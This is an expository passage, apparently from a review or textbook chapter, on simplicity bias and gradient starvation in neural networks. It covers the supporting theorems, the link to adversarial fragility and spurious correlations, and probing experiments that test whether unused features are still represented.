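### Why the gradient fades

With the logistic loss, or cross-entropy for several classes, the gradient shrinks gradually but never reaches zero. The slope of log(1 + e^(−q)) is −1/(1 + e^q), so each example's contribution to the gradient contains the factor 1/(1 + e^q). This factor is 0.5 at q = 0 and 0.0067 at q = 5, about 75 times smaller.

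The factor is the same for every weight in the network. If the linear feature alone has brought an example to q = 5, that example also contributes 75 times less to learning the slab, even though the network has not yet used the slab at all. Training longer helps very little because q grows at a rate proportional to e^(−q), so moving from q = 5 to q = 10 takes roughly 150 times as long as reaching 5 did.

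*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for a version of this effect that depends on frequency. In its simplified setting, one feature appears in every example of a class and a second appears in only a fraction λ of them. The network detects the frequent feature first, which shrinks the gradient for the rarer one.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of unequal strength. They first trained a ReLU network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate them with a margin of 0.1. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close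 to the data. Longer training, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random units during training) and a different optimizer all failed to restore the curved boundary.

The core of their mathematical argument fits in one equation. Suppose that every example shows two features, one with strength a and the other with strength b, and that the classifier computes q = a·w₁ + b·w₂. Training minimizes the logistic loss plus a weight penalty, (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), where λ now sets the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to w₂ to zero gives

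w₂ = b·α/λ, with α = 1/(1 + e^q).

The fading factor α thus determines how much weight the second feature gets. With λ = 0.1, b = 1 and a = 1, α is 0.106 and each feature contributes 1.06 to q. If a increases to 3, α falls to 0.034, and the first feature contributes 3.02 while the second contributes only 0.34. The second feature is as informative as before, but the classifier uses it about a third as much because the first feature has become stronger.

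Pezeshki and colleagues derive the general version for networks so wide that their weights hardly move during training. In this limit, which theorists call the neural tangent kernel regime, the output is approximately a linear function of the weights, and the network can have any number of layers. A matrix records how each example's output responds to each weight. Multiplying each of its rows by that example's label and decomposing the result into singular vectors gives a list of features, each with a strength sⱼ, and a table U that records how much of each feature each example contains. Every training example i has its own factor αᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(qᵢ)), and at the end of training these factors satisfy

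log((1 − αᵢ)/αᵢ) = (1/λ)·Σₘ Kᵢₘ·αₘ, with K = U·S²·Uᵀ,

where S is the diagonal matrix of strengths. The left side equals qᵢ. The entry Kᵢₘ measures how far learning from example m also raises the score of example i. The network's final response to feature j is zⱼ = (sⱼ²/λ)·Σᵢ Uᵢⱼ·αᵢ.

If every example contained a single feature of its own, K would be diagonal and no feature could affect another. Pezeshki and colleagues introduce a small overlap between two features and prove that, if s₁ is greater than s₂, the derivative of z₂ with respect to s₁² is negative. They define starvation as this effect, in which strengthening one feature lowers the network's final response to another. They also use the equations to design spectral decoupling, a penalty on the logits that removes the interaction.

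The result falls short of extreme simplicity bias in two respects. First, a negative derivative means only that the response to the weaker feature shrinks, and it may not disappear. Second, the theorem compares features by strength rather than simplicity, and strength depends on how sensitive the untrained network is to a feature and how many examples contain it. The theorem applies to a linear coordinate and a slab only if the untrained network responds more strongly to the linear one, which is plausible but is an additional assumption.

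Fading gradients also cannot explain the result on noisy LMS-7. For the training examples that the linear rule gets wrong, q is negative and the factor is above one half, so these examples keep contributing strongly to the gradient however well the network fits the rest. In the crescents experiment, the errors left by a straight line were enough to make the network bend its boundary towards the second feature, but in noisy LMS-7 the network memorized the errors instead. Cancellation may explain this, because the slab values of the misclassified examples are as symmetric as those of the other examples, so their gradients largely cancel along a slab direction despite being large. None of these theorems covers noisy LMS-7.

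### Why more training need not help

A fading gradient slows all the weights equally, including those for the linear feature. This delays learning but doesn't obviously change what the network eventually learns. Soudry and colleagues proved that linear classifiers, whose gradients fade in the same way, still slowly approach the boundary with the largest margin. If networks behaved like this, they would eventually use the slabs if trained for long enough.

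The corresponding theorem for nonlinear networks, by Lyu and Li, is weaker. It applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks of any depth have this property if they have no added constants after the first layer. Once the loss is low enough, the weights grow without limit and their direction settles at a point that meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for the largest margin. Every largest-margin solution meets these conditions, but many solutions with smaller margins do too, and a network can settle permanently on one of them.

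In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) worked out where training ends up in one such case. They studied two-layer networks, which have one hidden layer and an output layer, with leaky ReLU units that scale down negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. Training starts from very small weights and follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The data must be linearly separable and symmetric, so that for every example x with label y, the dataset also contains −x with label −y.

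At the start the output is almost zero, so every example has the same factor of one half in the gradient and the units develop independently. In each symmetric pair of examples, the nonlinear parts of a unit's response cancel, so the unit gets the same gradient as a linear classifier would. Every unit turns towards the average of y·x or away from it, and the network soon behaves as if it had only two units. These two then rotate until they form the linear classifier with the largest margin. With m units, this happens with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)), or 99.8% for ten units. The exceptions occur when all the units start on the same side. Lyu and colleagues call this a form of extreme simplicity bias, because the network is linear at the end of training as well as at the beginning.

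In this setting, the linear classifier also has the largest margin in the space of weights, so choosing it sacrifices no margin there. The account by Shah and colleagues, in which the simple boundary does sacrifice margin, involves slabs, which the symmetry condition excludes. If a positive LSN example has slab value +1, symmetry would require its mirror image, with slab value −1, to be negative, but all LSN examples with slab value −1 are positive.

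The second main theorem of Lyu and colleagues drops the symmetry assumption and comes closer to the slab experiments. They add three positive examples to any linearly separable dataset. One lies far out along the direction w* in which the best linear classifier separates the classes. The other two lie just on the positive side of the boundary, far apart in opposite directions along it. The distant point dominates the early gradient and turns the units towards w*. The other two force a straight boundary to have a small margin, while a bent one could have a larger margin. With probability at least 1 − 2^(−m), gradient flow still converges to a straight boundary with a smaller margin than the network could have achieved. The theorem describes the limit of infinite training time, so training longer would not bend the boundary.

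These results apply only where a linear classifier suffices. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) removed that restriction for the early part of training. It too uses networks with one hidden layer, very small initial weights and gradient flow, with a slightly smoothed ReLU. While the weights are small, each unit's growth depends only on its direction, through a function G that is half the average, over the training data, of the label times the unit's activation. Each unit turns as it grows, and its size increases exponentially at a rate given by G in its direction. Units that reach a direction where G is largest in absolute value soon become much larger than the others. The number of such directions depends on the data and not on the number of units.

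In the first two coordinates of LSN, a unit of length 1 has G = 0.25 if it points along the linear coordinate and G = 0.125 if it points along the slab. In the time the first unit takes to grow a millionfold, the second would grow only a thousandfold if it kept its direction. In fact, it would also turn towards the linear coordinate. Smaller initial weights prolong this phase and so widen the gap.

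Tsoy and Konstantinov had to return to a special kind of data to follow training to its end. In two of the coordinates, the positive examples cluster around (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the negative ones around (0, 1) and (0, −1), so no straight line separates them. G then has four extreme directions, one for each cluster, and the large units line up with them. For late training, Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that a network with four units, started in those directions, converges to a balanced solution, and they support this with partial proofs and simulations. If this assumption holds, every sufficiently wide network started from small enough weights converges to the same four directions. They also trained a network with 4,096 units on such data. Almost all the units ended up in the four directions, and the few that did not had smaller weights.

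In their account, this convergence is how a network loses its other features. The large units grow without limit, so the other units' share of the output approaches zero, and those units include any random initial features that might have been useful for a different task. Training can leave these features in place but so small by comparison that a later classifier would need enormous weights to use them. Tsoy and Konstantinov found signs of this in a network trained on dominoes. In the theorem, however, "simple" means that the network uses only a few directions, all of which it needs to fit the data, so the theorem doesn't address a choice between a simple predictive feature and a complex one.

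For deep networks, the theory covers the end of training better than the beginning. In addition to the theorem by Lyu and Li, Lyu and colleagues proved that if the weights of a homogeneous network of any depth are large and already point close enough to a local optimum of the margin, gradient flow stays close to that optimum and ends with the same margin. A deep network that meets these conditions while using only the simple feature will therefore not find a better optimum. But neither theorem determines which optimum a deep network approaches. The proofs that training first learns the linear coordinate, or a few dominant directions, all concern networks with a single hidden layer. The starvation theorem applies to deeper networks only under the assumption that their weights barely move, which is nearly the opposite of the other proofs, where the initial weights are small and the units turn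 a great deal. The claim that networks like ResNet50 learn the simple feature first rests on experiments.

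## How reliance on one feature makes a network fragile

A network that uses only the linear coordinate of LMS-5 classifies ordinary test examples perfectly, because that coordinate is enough to predict the label. But it can fail when inputs differ from the training data. Someone may create an adversarial example by altering an input slightly to flip the prediction, or the simple feature may stop predicting the label. Shah and colleagues argue that extreme simplicity bias leaves networks vulnerable to both.

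### The margin that unused features would add

In LMS-5, every example lies at least 0.1 from the nearest threshold on each coordinate. If a network uses only one coordinate, an example at the edge of its interval therefore crosses the boundary after a shift of 0.1 in that coordinate.

As in the two-number swan example, a classifier that uses all d coordinates can do better. Let each coordinate contribute a score equal to its distance from the nearest threshold, positive in the intervals of the positive class and negative in the others, and let the classifier add the scores. For a positive example, every score is at least 0.1 and the sum is at least 0.1·d. Changing one coordinate by some amount lowers the sum by at most that amount. Among all changes of total length L (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), the most damaging one spreads equally over the coordinates and lowers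 the sum by L·√d. Flipping the prediction therefore requires

L ≥ 0.1·d/√d = 0.1·√d,

which is 0.71 for 50 coordinates and 1.58 for 250. The same argument holds for negative examples with the signs reversed.

These idealized figures assume that the classifier places every threshold in the middle of its gap and weights all features equally. They also describe the worst case, in which an example lies at the edge of its interval on every coordinate the classifier uses. Examples often lie at the edge on one coordinate but practically never on fifty at once. An average LMS-5 example lies 0.55 from the boundary of the linear rule and about 1.2 from the boundary of the summing classifier, so the extra features roughly double the distance for typical examples instead of multiplying it by seven. In both the worst case and the average case, the distance grows with √d if the classifier uses all the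 features and stays constant if it uses one.

### One perturbation for every input

To find where the trained networks were weak, Shah and colleagues computed universal adversarial perturbations, each a single fixed change that flips the predictions for many different inputs when added to them. Almost all of each perturbation fell on the simple feature: 99.6% on the linear coordinate in LMS-5, 99.9% on the 5-slab in MS-(5,7), and 99.3% on the digit in the dominoes, where it altered only a few pixels. A perturbation spread evenly over the fifty coordinates of LMS-5 would have put 2% on the linear one.

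A network that relies on one feature classifies every input using the same few thresholds, which is why one fixed change can affect so many inputs. On the linear coordinate, a positive shift moves every negative example towards the single threshold at zero. It cannot cause errors on the positive examples, so accuracy falls to 50% at worst. On a 5-slab, a shift can cause errors in both classes, because the classes alternate between intervals whose centres are 0.44 apart. A shift of 0.44 moves four of the five intervals exactly onto a neighbour of the other class.

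The fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks had essentially the same universal perturbation, although they process their inputs in very different ways. Shah and colleagues conclude that perturbations transfer between networks because the same feature is the simplest one for all of them. This would explain why a perturbation computed against one real image classifier often causes errors in another. However, the networks trained on the slab data shared a simplest feature because the experimenters had built it into the data. The explanation applies to photographs only if classifiers share a simple feature there too, and the experiments do not identify one.

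Relying on one feature also causes the opposite failure, in which the network's answer stays the same when it should change. Changing the vehicle in a domino, for example, has no effect on the answer. Shah and colleagues connect this failure with reports that image classifiers sometimes keep their prediction after an edit changes what the picture shows.

### Shifts and misplaced confidence

When the simple feature stops predicting the label, the network has no other feature to use, which is why randomizing that feature reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance. If spurious features tend to be simple, as Shah and colleagues hypothesize, the same would happen with real-world data whenever a spurious feature changes.

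Some methods for detecting unusual inputs monitor the logits or the probabilities computed from them. Shah and colleagues point out that these methods may fail, because the logits stay the same when the complex features change.

Shah and colleagues also conclude that simplicity bias can explain overconfidence. A network should be confident only if the predictive features agree. After the 49 slabs in LMS-5 were randomized, each pointed to the wrong class about half the time, so about 24 of them contradicted the label in a typical example, yet the logits were as far from zero as before. One reviewer objected that simplicity bias is only one possible explanation for overconfidence. The experiment also supports that explanation only for inputs whose features conflict. Image classifiers are often overconfident on ordinary test images too, but the networks trained on LMS-5 classified all ordinary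 test examples correctly, so their confidence there was justified.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is one way to push a network toward a larger margin. At every training update, it searches for the change to each example that raises the loss most within a fixed size limit, then trains the network on the altered examples. The usual search method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps that increase the loss and returns to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. Shah and colleagues used 40 PGD steps.

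On the dominoes, the attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.30. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of test images the network still classified correctly under attack.

| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 0.000 | 0.991 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.000 | 0.981 |
| ResNet50 | 0.001 | 0.982 |

Accuracy on unaltered images stayed at 99.9% or higher, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the networks still ignored the photographs. Their evidence is a column of accuracies between 0.49 and 0.50 headed "CIFAR10-randomized". Such scores after redrawing the photographs would mean that the networks relied on them entirely, which contradicts the conclusion. The heading should probably be "MNIST-randomized", which would make the scores support the conclusion, because the column also gives about 0.5 for the networks with standard training, and other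 tests had shown that those networks rely on the digit.

The result also weakens the link between relying on one feature and being fragile. Both kinds of training produced networks that used only the digit, but standard training left them defenceless against attacks with a budget of 0.30, while adversarial training made them resist almost every attack. The difference came from how the networks recognized the digit, which consists of many pixels and can be recognized in robust or fragile ways.

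The photographs could not have helped much at this budget either. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.30 leaves a white stroke clearly brighter than its black background, but it can hide the details that distinguish an automobile from a truck. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 photographs with a budget of only 0.03 in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. Among networks without adversarial training, those that had classified at least 96% of the unaltered photographs correctly got between 17% and 41% right under PGD. An adversarially trained network would do better, but at ten times that budget the digit would probably still be the more reliable feature.

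A second experiment was a fairer test of the idea, because resisting large perturbations required the complex features. Shah and colleagues built a dataset called AdvMS-(5,7), with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs. The distance from an interval's edge to the nearest threshold was 0.05 for the 5-slabs and 0.15 for the 7-slabs, so the complex features were individually harder to attack. They report a largest possible margin of 0.30 for a classifier that uses only the 5-slabs and about 0.62 for one that uses all 20 slabs. The worst-case formula gives 0.16 and 0.50; the reported values are presumably larger because none of the 6,000 training examples lies at the edge of all its intervals. For perturbations of size between 0.30 and 0.62, a robust classifier exists but must use 7-slabs.

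Adversarially trained networks with two layers of 200 units reached 100% robust accuracy for perturbation budgets up to 0.1 and failed from 0.2 upwards. With 1,000 units per layer, they succeeded up to 0.25 and failed from 0.30, and 2,000 units brought no further improvement. The networks that succeeded combined several 5-slabs and ignored the 7-slabs, while those that failed did no better than guessing, even on unaltered examples.

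Adversarial training therefore made the networks use more features, but only simple ones. The failures above 0.30 are harder to interpret, since a network that guesses shows no preference for any feature. Shah and colleagues attribute these failures to difficulties with optimization, probably because a budget of 0.30 is enough to push any single coordinate across its gap. A network that has learned only one or two features gains nothing from them under attack, so it gets no training signal leading it to the others.

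### Does simplicity bias cause adversarial examples in general?

A reviewer of Shah and colleagues' paper called generalizing from these datasets to others "a large leap of faith". Another pointed out that some of the phenomena, such as spurious features, had no formal definition, so it was unclear what it would mean to explain them. In the published abstract, Shah and colleagues say only that extreme simplicity bias "could" explain fragility, but in the body they still say that it explains why perturbations transfer. Later papers sometimes omit this qualification. *DIVE* (2024), a paper on graph classification, presents simplicity bias and gradient starvation as explanations of why small shifts and adversarial perturbations degrade performance.

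Shah and colleagues list four rival explanations for adversarial examples: too little training data, computational limits, unsuitable architectures, and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) discusses two others in detail, one of which is that networks are approximately linear, so tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up to a large change in the output. Several groups have proved that networks with random weights have adversarial examples for this reason. These networks are untrained, so adversarial examples can arise without a bias acquired in training.

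The other explanation, by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), is that images contain non-robust features, patterns that predict the label well but look like noise to people and that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. They found that networks learn these features together with robust ones. This suggests that networks are fragile partly because they use patterns that people would ignore, which does not fit well with exclusive reliance on one simple feature. The two accounts could both be right if non-robust features are simple for a network, but their noise-like appearance does not show whether they are.

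*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies data that form k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another, and all examples in a cluster have the same label. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can classify such data robustly. It has one hidden unit per cluster, active only for examples from that cluster, and flipping the network's prediction takes a change to the input larger than √d/8.

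Gradient flow doesn't find this network. Frei and colleagues proved that once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow converges to networks that classify new examples correctly but can be fooled by a change of order √(d/k), provided that each class has a constant share of the clusters. With 100 clusters, this is about a tenth of √d, ignoring constants. Unlike the earlier theorem of Vardi and colleagues, the result covers new examples as well as training examples and allows many more training examples than dimensions. The perturbation points along the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. It is universal because only its sign depends on the example, and transferable because it works against every network to which gradient flow can converge. Universal and transferable perturbations can therefore arise in networks that use all the clusters.

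Here the networks are fragile because they respond to too many directions, whereas the slab networks used too few features. The two results are consistent if the distance to the boundary is treated as the score divided by the sensitivity, which is the rate at which the score falls in the most damaging direction. A slab example contains all d features. Using them all raises the score in proportion to d but the sensitivity only in proportion to √d, so the distance grows. A cluster example contains only one feature, its own cluster's direction. Responding to the other k − 1 directions adds nothing to its score but gives an attacker more ways to lower it. The sensitivity is then about √(k/d) for a score of about 1, so the distance shrinks to about √(d/k). Whether using more features makes a network more robust therefore depends on whether those features occur together in the same input.

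Li and colleagues followed the training of similar networks step by step and proved that each hidden unit's weights converge to the average of the cluster centres in one class. They call this feature averaging and consider it a form of simplicity bias, because the resulting boundary is almost linear while the robust one has many bends. In this broader sense, simplicity bias produces adversarial examples even though the network ignores no feature. Their theorem requires the number of dimensions to be at least of order k¹⁰ for k clusters, which means billions of dimensions for ten clusters, but they observed the same averaging in an experiment with ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions.

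They also proved that training with a separate label for each cluster produces a network that resists changes of order √d. Li and colleagues then trained networks on all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and merged the classes into two afterward. These networks were more robust than networks trained on the two merged classes from the start. On the artificial clusters, adversarial training partly separated the features and made the network much more robust, though slightly less so than the finer labels did. Adversarial training worked better here than on AdvMS-(5,7), but the cluster features are all equally simple, so it did not have to overcome a preference for simpler ones.

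Chang and colleagues came closest to testing the claim on large modern networks. They fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text, on CIFAR-10. They varied the strength of the bias by changing the smoothness of the activation function in two convolutional networks and by rescaling the normalization layers in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They measured simplicity bias as the ratio of a network's sensitivity to coarse, gradual patterns to its sensitivity to fine detail. In the transformer, lowering this ratio from 3.31 to 2.64 raised accuracy under the PGD attack from 17.3% to 32.5%, while accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. In the smaller convolutional network, lowering it from 2.39 to 1.59 raised accuracy under the same attack from 26.6% to 41.2%.

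Networks with a weaker bias were more robust in these comparisons, but the pattern doesn't hold throughout. Before any modification, the larger convolutional network had the lowest ratio of the three, 0.57, but it was less robust to PGD than the smaller one. Against an attack that uses only the network's output scores, the transformer's accuracy stayed between 90.6% and 92.6% with no consistent trend. Since PGD depends on gradients, some of the apparent gain may mean only that the modified networks' gradients are harder for an attacker to follow. Perturbations computed on a network with a stronger bias also transferred better, as Shah and colleagues would predict, but by less than two percentage points. The ratio concerns the kinds of pattern a network responds to, so it can't be used to tell whether any of these networks ignored a feature that predicts the label.

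## Whether the complex feature is missing from the network or only unused

The randomization test measures reliance, which is how much a network's output changes when a feature changes. A network that classifies every domino by its digit does not rely on the photograph, but its layers may still distinguish automobiles from trucks. If they do, fitting new weights in the last layer may be enough to repair the network, and that takes minutes. Otherwise, someone has to retrain the network with different data or a different method.

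### Reading a feature from the activations

For each image, every unit in a network outputs a number called its activation. The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations. A linear probe is a separate weighted sum of the same activations. To fit one, researchers freeze the network, run labelled images through it, and use logistic regression to predict a chosen feature from the activations. The probe's accuracy on new images measures the feature's decodability.

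Suppose the second-to-last layer has only two units. One outputs 1 if the digit is a 1 and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs 1 for a truck and 0 for an automobile. If the last layer gives the first unit a weight of 10 and the second a weight of 0, the network's output doesn't depend on the vehicle, but a probe can still identify every vehicle from the second unit. The randomization test would give the same result for a network without the second unit.

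Last-layer retraining is the same procedure with a practical aim. The fitted weights replace the network's own last layer, and the earlier layers stay unchanged. In the original dominoes the digit and the vehicle always agree, so a new last layer trained on them could rely on the digit again. Researchers therefore use a balanced set, in which every combination of digit and vehicle is equally common and only the vehicle predicts the label. This repair needs information that the original training set doesn't contain, because that set has no mismatched dominoes.

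A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even random weights preserve much of the input. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, fitted probes to untrained networks. One dataset showed large letters made of small copies of another letter, with 23 possible letters for each, so guessing would be right 4.3% of the time. Using the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, the probes identified both the large and the small letter with more than 60% accuracy. In a second dataset, of coloured and textured shapes, probes identified the colour perfectly. Random weights scramble the pixel values without erasing them, and a probe with many activations to choose from can undo some of the scrambling. A probe accuracy of 60% after training could therefore reflect learning, no change or a loss. Hermann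 and Lampinen call a feature enhanced if it is more decodable after training than before, and suppressed if it is less decodable.

### Dominoes whose halves sometimes disagree

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used probes to look for the complex feature in networks trained on dominoes. They trained ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, from random weights on three datasets. The top half of each image was always a handwritten 0 or 1. The bottom half was a handwritten 7 or 9 in MNIST-MNIST, a picture of a coat or dress in MNIST-Fashion, and a photograph of an automobile or truck in MNIST-CIFAR. The bottom half was the core feature and determined the label, while the top digit was the spurious feature and agreed with the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images.

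The test images contained all four combinations of digit and bottom half in equal numbers. When the digit had agreed with the label in every training image, worst-group accuracy was 0%. This is equivalent to the randomized accuracy of 50% that Shah and colleagues reported. A network that uses only the digit is right on the half of the test images where the digit agrees with the label and wrong on the other half, so its average accuracy is 50% and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

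Kirichenko and colleagues then looked for the core feature in two ways. The simpler was to replace the digit with a black rectangle and measure how often the network still classified the image correctly, which they called *core-only accuracy*. This measure can mislead, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0 and a network that looks only at the top half may treat a black rectangle as a 1, but it does work for comparisons. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) compares pairs of fully correlated dominoes that have the same core feature but different spurious ones. Core-only accuracy stayed above 98% when the spurious half was harder to learn than the core half, and dropped to about 50% when it was easier.

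The second method was to fit a probe to the last convolutional layer using balanced data. At 99% and 95% correlation, the probe's worst-group accuracy in all three datasets came close to that of a network trained and tested on the core half alone. The probed networks had therefore learned the complex feature well, including when it was images of automobiles and trucks. *The Rich and the Simple* later used the same measure, at 95% correlation, to compare optimizers.

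At 100% correlation, the result depends on the dataset. As a baseline, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the digits alone and then fitted probes for the bottom halves, which the networks had not seen in training.

| Dataset | Probe accuracy after training on digits alone | Probe accuracy after training on fully correlated dominoes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST-MNIST | 92.5% | 99% |
| MNIST-Fashion | 92.1% | about the same |
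| MNIST-CIFAR | 61.4% | about the same |

Training with the bottom half present made it clearly more decodable only in MNIST-MNIST. In MNIST-Fashion the probe did well, but it would have done equally well with filters learned from digits alone. In MNIST-CIFAR it did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues write that even in the hardest cases the networks still represent information about the complex feature, but their own baseline leaves little support for this in MNIST-CIFAR at full correlation. The exception to their finding is a perfect correlation combined with a large gap in complexity, which is also the case that Shah and colleagues had studied. In that case the network has hardly learned the vehicle, rather than learning it and leaving it unused.

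### What a few counterexamples change

In a training set of 50,000 dominoes, the digit gives the wrong answer for 2,500 images at 95% correlation, 500 at 99%, and none at 100%. The fading factor from the logistic loss, 1/(1 + e^q), explains why such a small number of images can make a difference.

Suppose the network has so far learned only the digit, which moves the logit by s towards the class it indicates. The 47,500 matching images have q = s and pull s upwards with a total strength of 47,500/(1 + e^s). The 2,500 mismatched images have q = −s and pull it downwards with a strength of 2,500/(1 + e^(−s)). The digit's influence stops growing when these strengths are equal, which happens at e^s = 19, or s ≈ 2.94, where each is 2,375. But the vehicle indicates the correct class in every image, so all 50,000 images pull in the same direction on any weight that responds to it, with a combined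 strength of 4,750. At the start of training, when every factor is one half, the combined strength is 25,000. The signal for the vehicle therefore falls to 19% of its initial value and stays there until the network finds some way to fit the mismatched images.

At 99% correlation the same calculation gives 990, or 4% of the initial value. At 100% nothing stops s from growing, and the signal for the vehicle falls to 335 at s = 5 and to about 2 at s = 10. The calculation treats the vehicle as a single signal of constant strength, but a real network has to build its representation of the vehicle over many layers. The calculation therefore explains why the incentive to learn the vehicle persists, but not how fast the network learns it.

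Networks don't always learn the complex feature even when they have an incentive to. In noisy LMS-7, the linear rule also got about 5% of the training examples wrong, but the networks memorized those examples instead of learning a slab. They probably had more success with the photographs because even a linear classifier can partly separate automobiles from trucks, so the gradients from different photographs partly add up from the start of training, while those from a symmetric slab cancel.

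Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, ruled out memorization by generating new examples throughout training. Each example was a list of +1s and −1s, and each feature was the product of a fixed subset of them, which is harder to learn when the subset is larger. In one experiment, the core feature was a product of ten numbers, the spurious feature was a product of four others, and the two agreed in 90% of the examples. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 units. Even when the features agreed in 99% of the examples, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, but the spurious feature delayed them. As the correlation between the features increased, the delay changed little at first, then rose steeply past a certain point. Simpler spurious features generally caused longer delays, though one almost as complex as the core feature still slowed learning considerably.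 When the dataset was limited, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse final performance.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that the threshold exists partly because the spurious feature's gradient exceeds the core feature's only if the correlation is high enough. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition of this kind for very wide networks whose weights barely move. If the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share α of the examples, the network initially learns it faster than the core feature when

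βₛ·(2α − 1) > β_c,

where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features. At α = 1 the spurious feature only has to be the stronger one. At α = 0.95 it has to be at least 1.11 times as strong, and at α = 0.75 twice as strong. The condition concerns the start of training, so it does not settle whether the network learns the core feature later.

The experiments with products also show why retraining only the last layer can work. Most hidden units specialized, with some responding mainly to the numbers that made up the spurious feature and others gradually coming to respond to those that made up the core feature. The spurious feature's units kept responding to it after the network had fully learned the core feature. A new last layer can therefore lower the weights on these units without affecting the core feature's units, and Qiu and colleagues found that the improvement came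 mainly from this reduction.

### Birds and backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues also studied Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. In the standard version, the background matches the kind of bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images, a correlation of 95%. They trained a ResNet-50 on three versions of the dataset and tested it on the ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey.

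| Correlation in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.6% |

With no counterexamples in training, the network still recognized birds almost as well as a network trained on birds against grey, which scored 95.5%. But the ResNet-50 started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs of animals and objects, so it had useful features for telling animals apart before any training on Waterbirds. The result shows that further training did not destroy those features, but it does not establish that the network learned to recognize birds from Waterbirds despite the full correlation between bird and background.

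Waterbirds is also a poor test of simplicity bias, because neither feature seems much simpler than the other for this network. When Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task, making the background the target and the bird the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy at full correlation was 36.1%, almost the same as before. The logit for a whole image was also close to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. The network used both features and made errors when the background outweighed the bird. In the dominoes at full correlation, by contrast, one half of the image had no weight.

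Where a network has the core feature but gives it too little weight, retraining the last layer helps a great deal. In one run on the standard version of Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been a useful clue for most images. For stability, the retraining step averaged the weights of ten logistic regressions, each fitted on a different balanced subset of held-out images. This method requires someone to know the spurious feature and label it in those images.

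### Features that training weakens

Training can also make a predictive feature harder to decode than it was in the untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen found this with 100,000 images that combined ten shapes, ten colours and ten textures. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, a probe could decode colour from the trained AlexNet almost without error. It decoded shape much less accurately, and in two of the layers they examined, less accurately than before training. When shape and texture were the predictive features, the network favoured shape, and in one layer texture was harder to decode than before training. In both pairs, the trained network favoured the feature that had been easier to decode before training. Probing an untrained network may therefore be a way to predict, with little compute, which feature it will come to use.

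Hermann and Lampinen obtained a more extreme result with lists of 32 zeros and ones. The first half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The second half contained a difficult one, which depends on whether certain entries agree and has no linear correlation with the entries themselves. The difficult feature matched the label in 90% of the 256 training examples, and they varied how often the easy one did. A five-layer network used the difficult feature when the easy one was uninformative, but relied more on the easy one even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. The difficult feature could be reliably decoded only from networks that used it, and a nonlinear probe did not recover it much better than a linear one.

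A probe could still read a single entry with about 80% accuracy, even from the half of the list that did not help with the label, but the network lacked the combination of entries that makes up the feature. This is a reason to measure decodability with a linear probe. A sufficiently powerful nonlinear probe could compute the feature itself from raw inputs that the network had merely passed on, so its success would not show that the network had computed the feature.

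The easy feature in this experiment displaced the difficult one even though it was far from perfectly correlated with the label. Kirichenko and colleagues' networks, by contrast, learned the complex feature when the simple one was 99% correlated with the label. Several differences between the tasks could explain this. In the domino task, the complex half of the image always matched the label, there were many more training images, and the photographs contained some linear signal.

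Tsoy and Konstantinov tracked how well each feature could be decoded from a network as it trained. They made dominoes with ten classes, in which each digit always stood above photographs of the same class, and trained a ResNet-18 on them for 256 epochs. To match their theory, they started from weights 32 times smaller than usual. At intervals they froze the network, showed it test dominoes whose digits and photographs were unrelated, and fitted a probe to identify the photograph's class. The probe's accuracy rose quickly at first and peaked at about 45%. Guessing would give 10%, and the same architecture trained on the photographs alone reaches around 90%. A probe for the digit reached about 99%.

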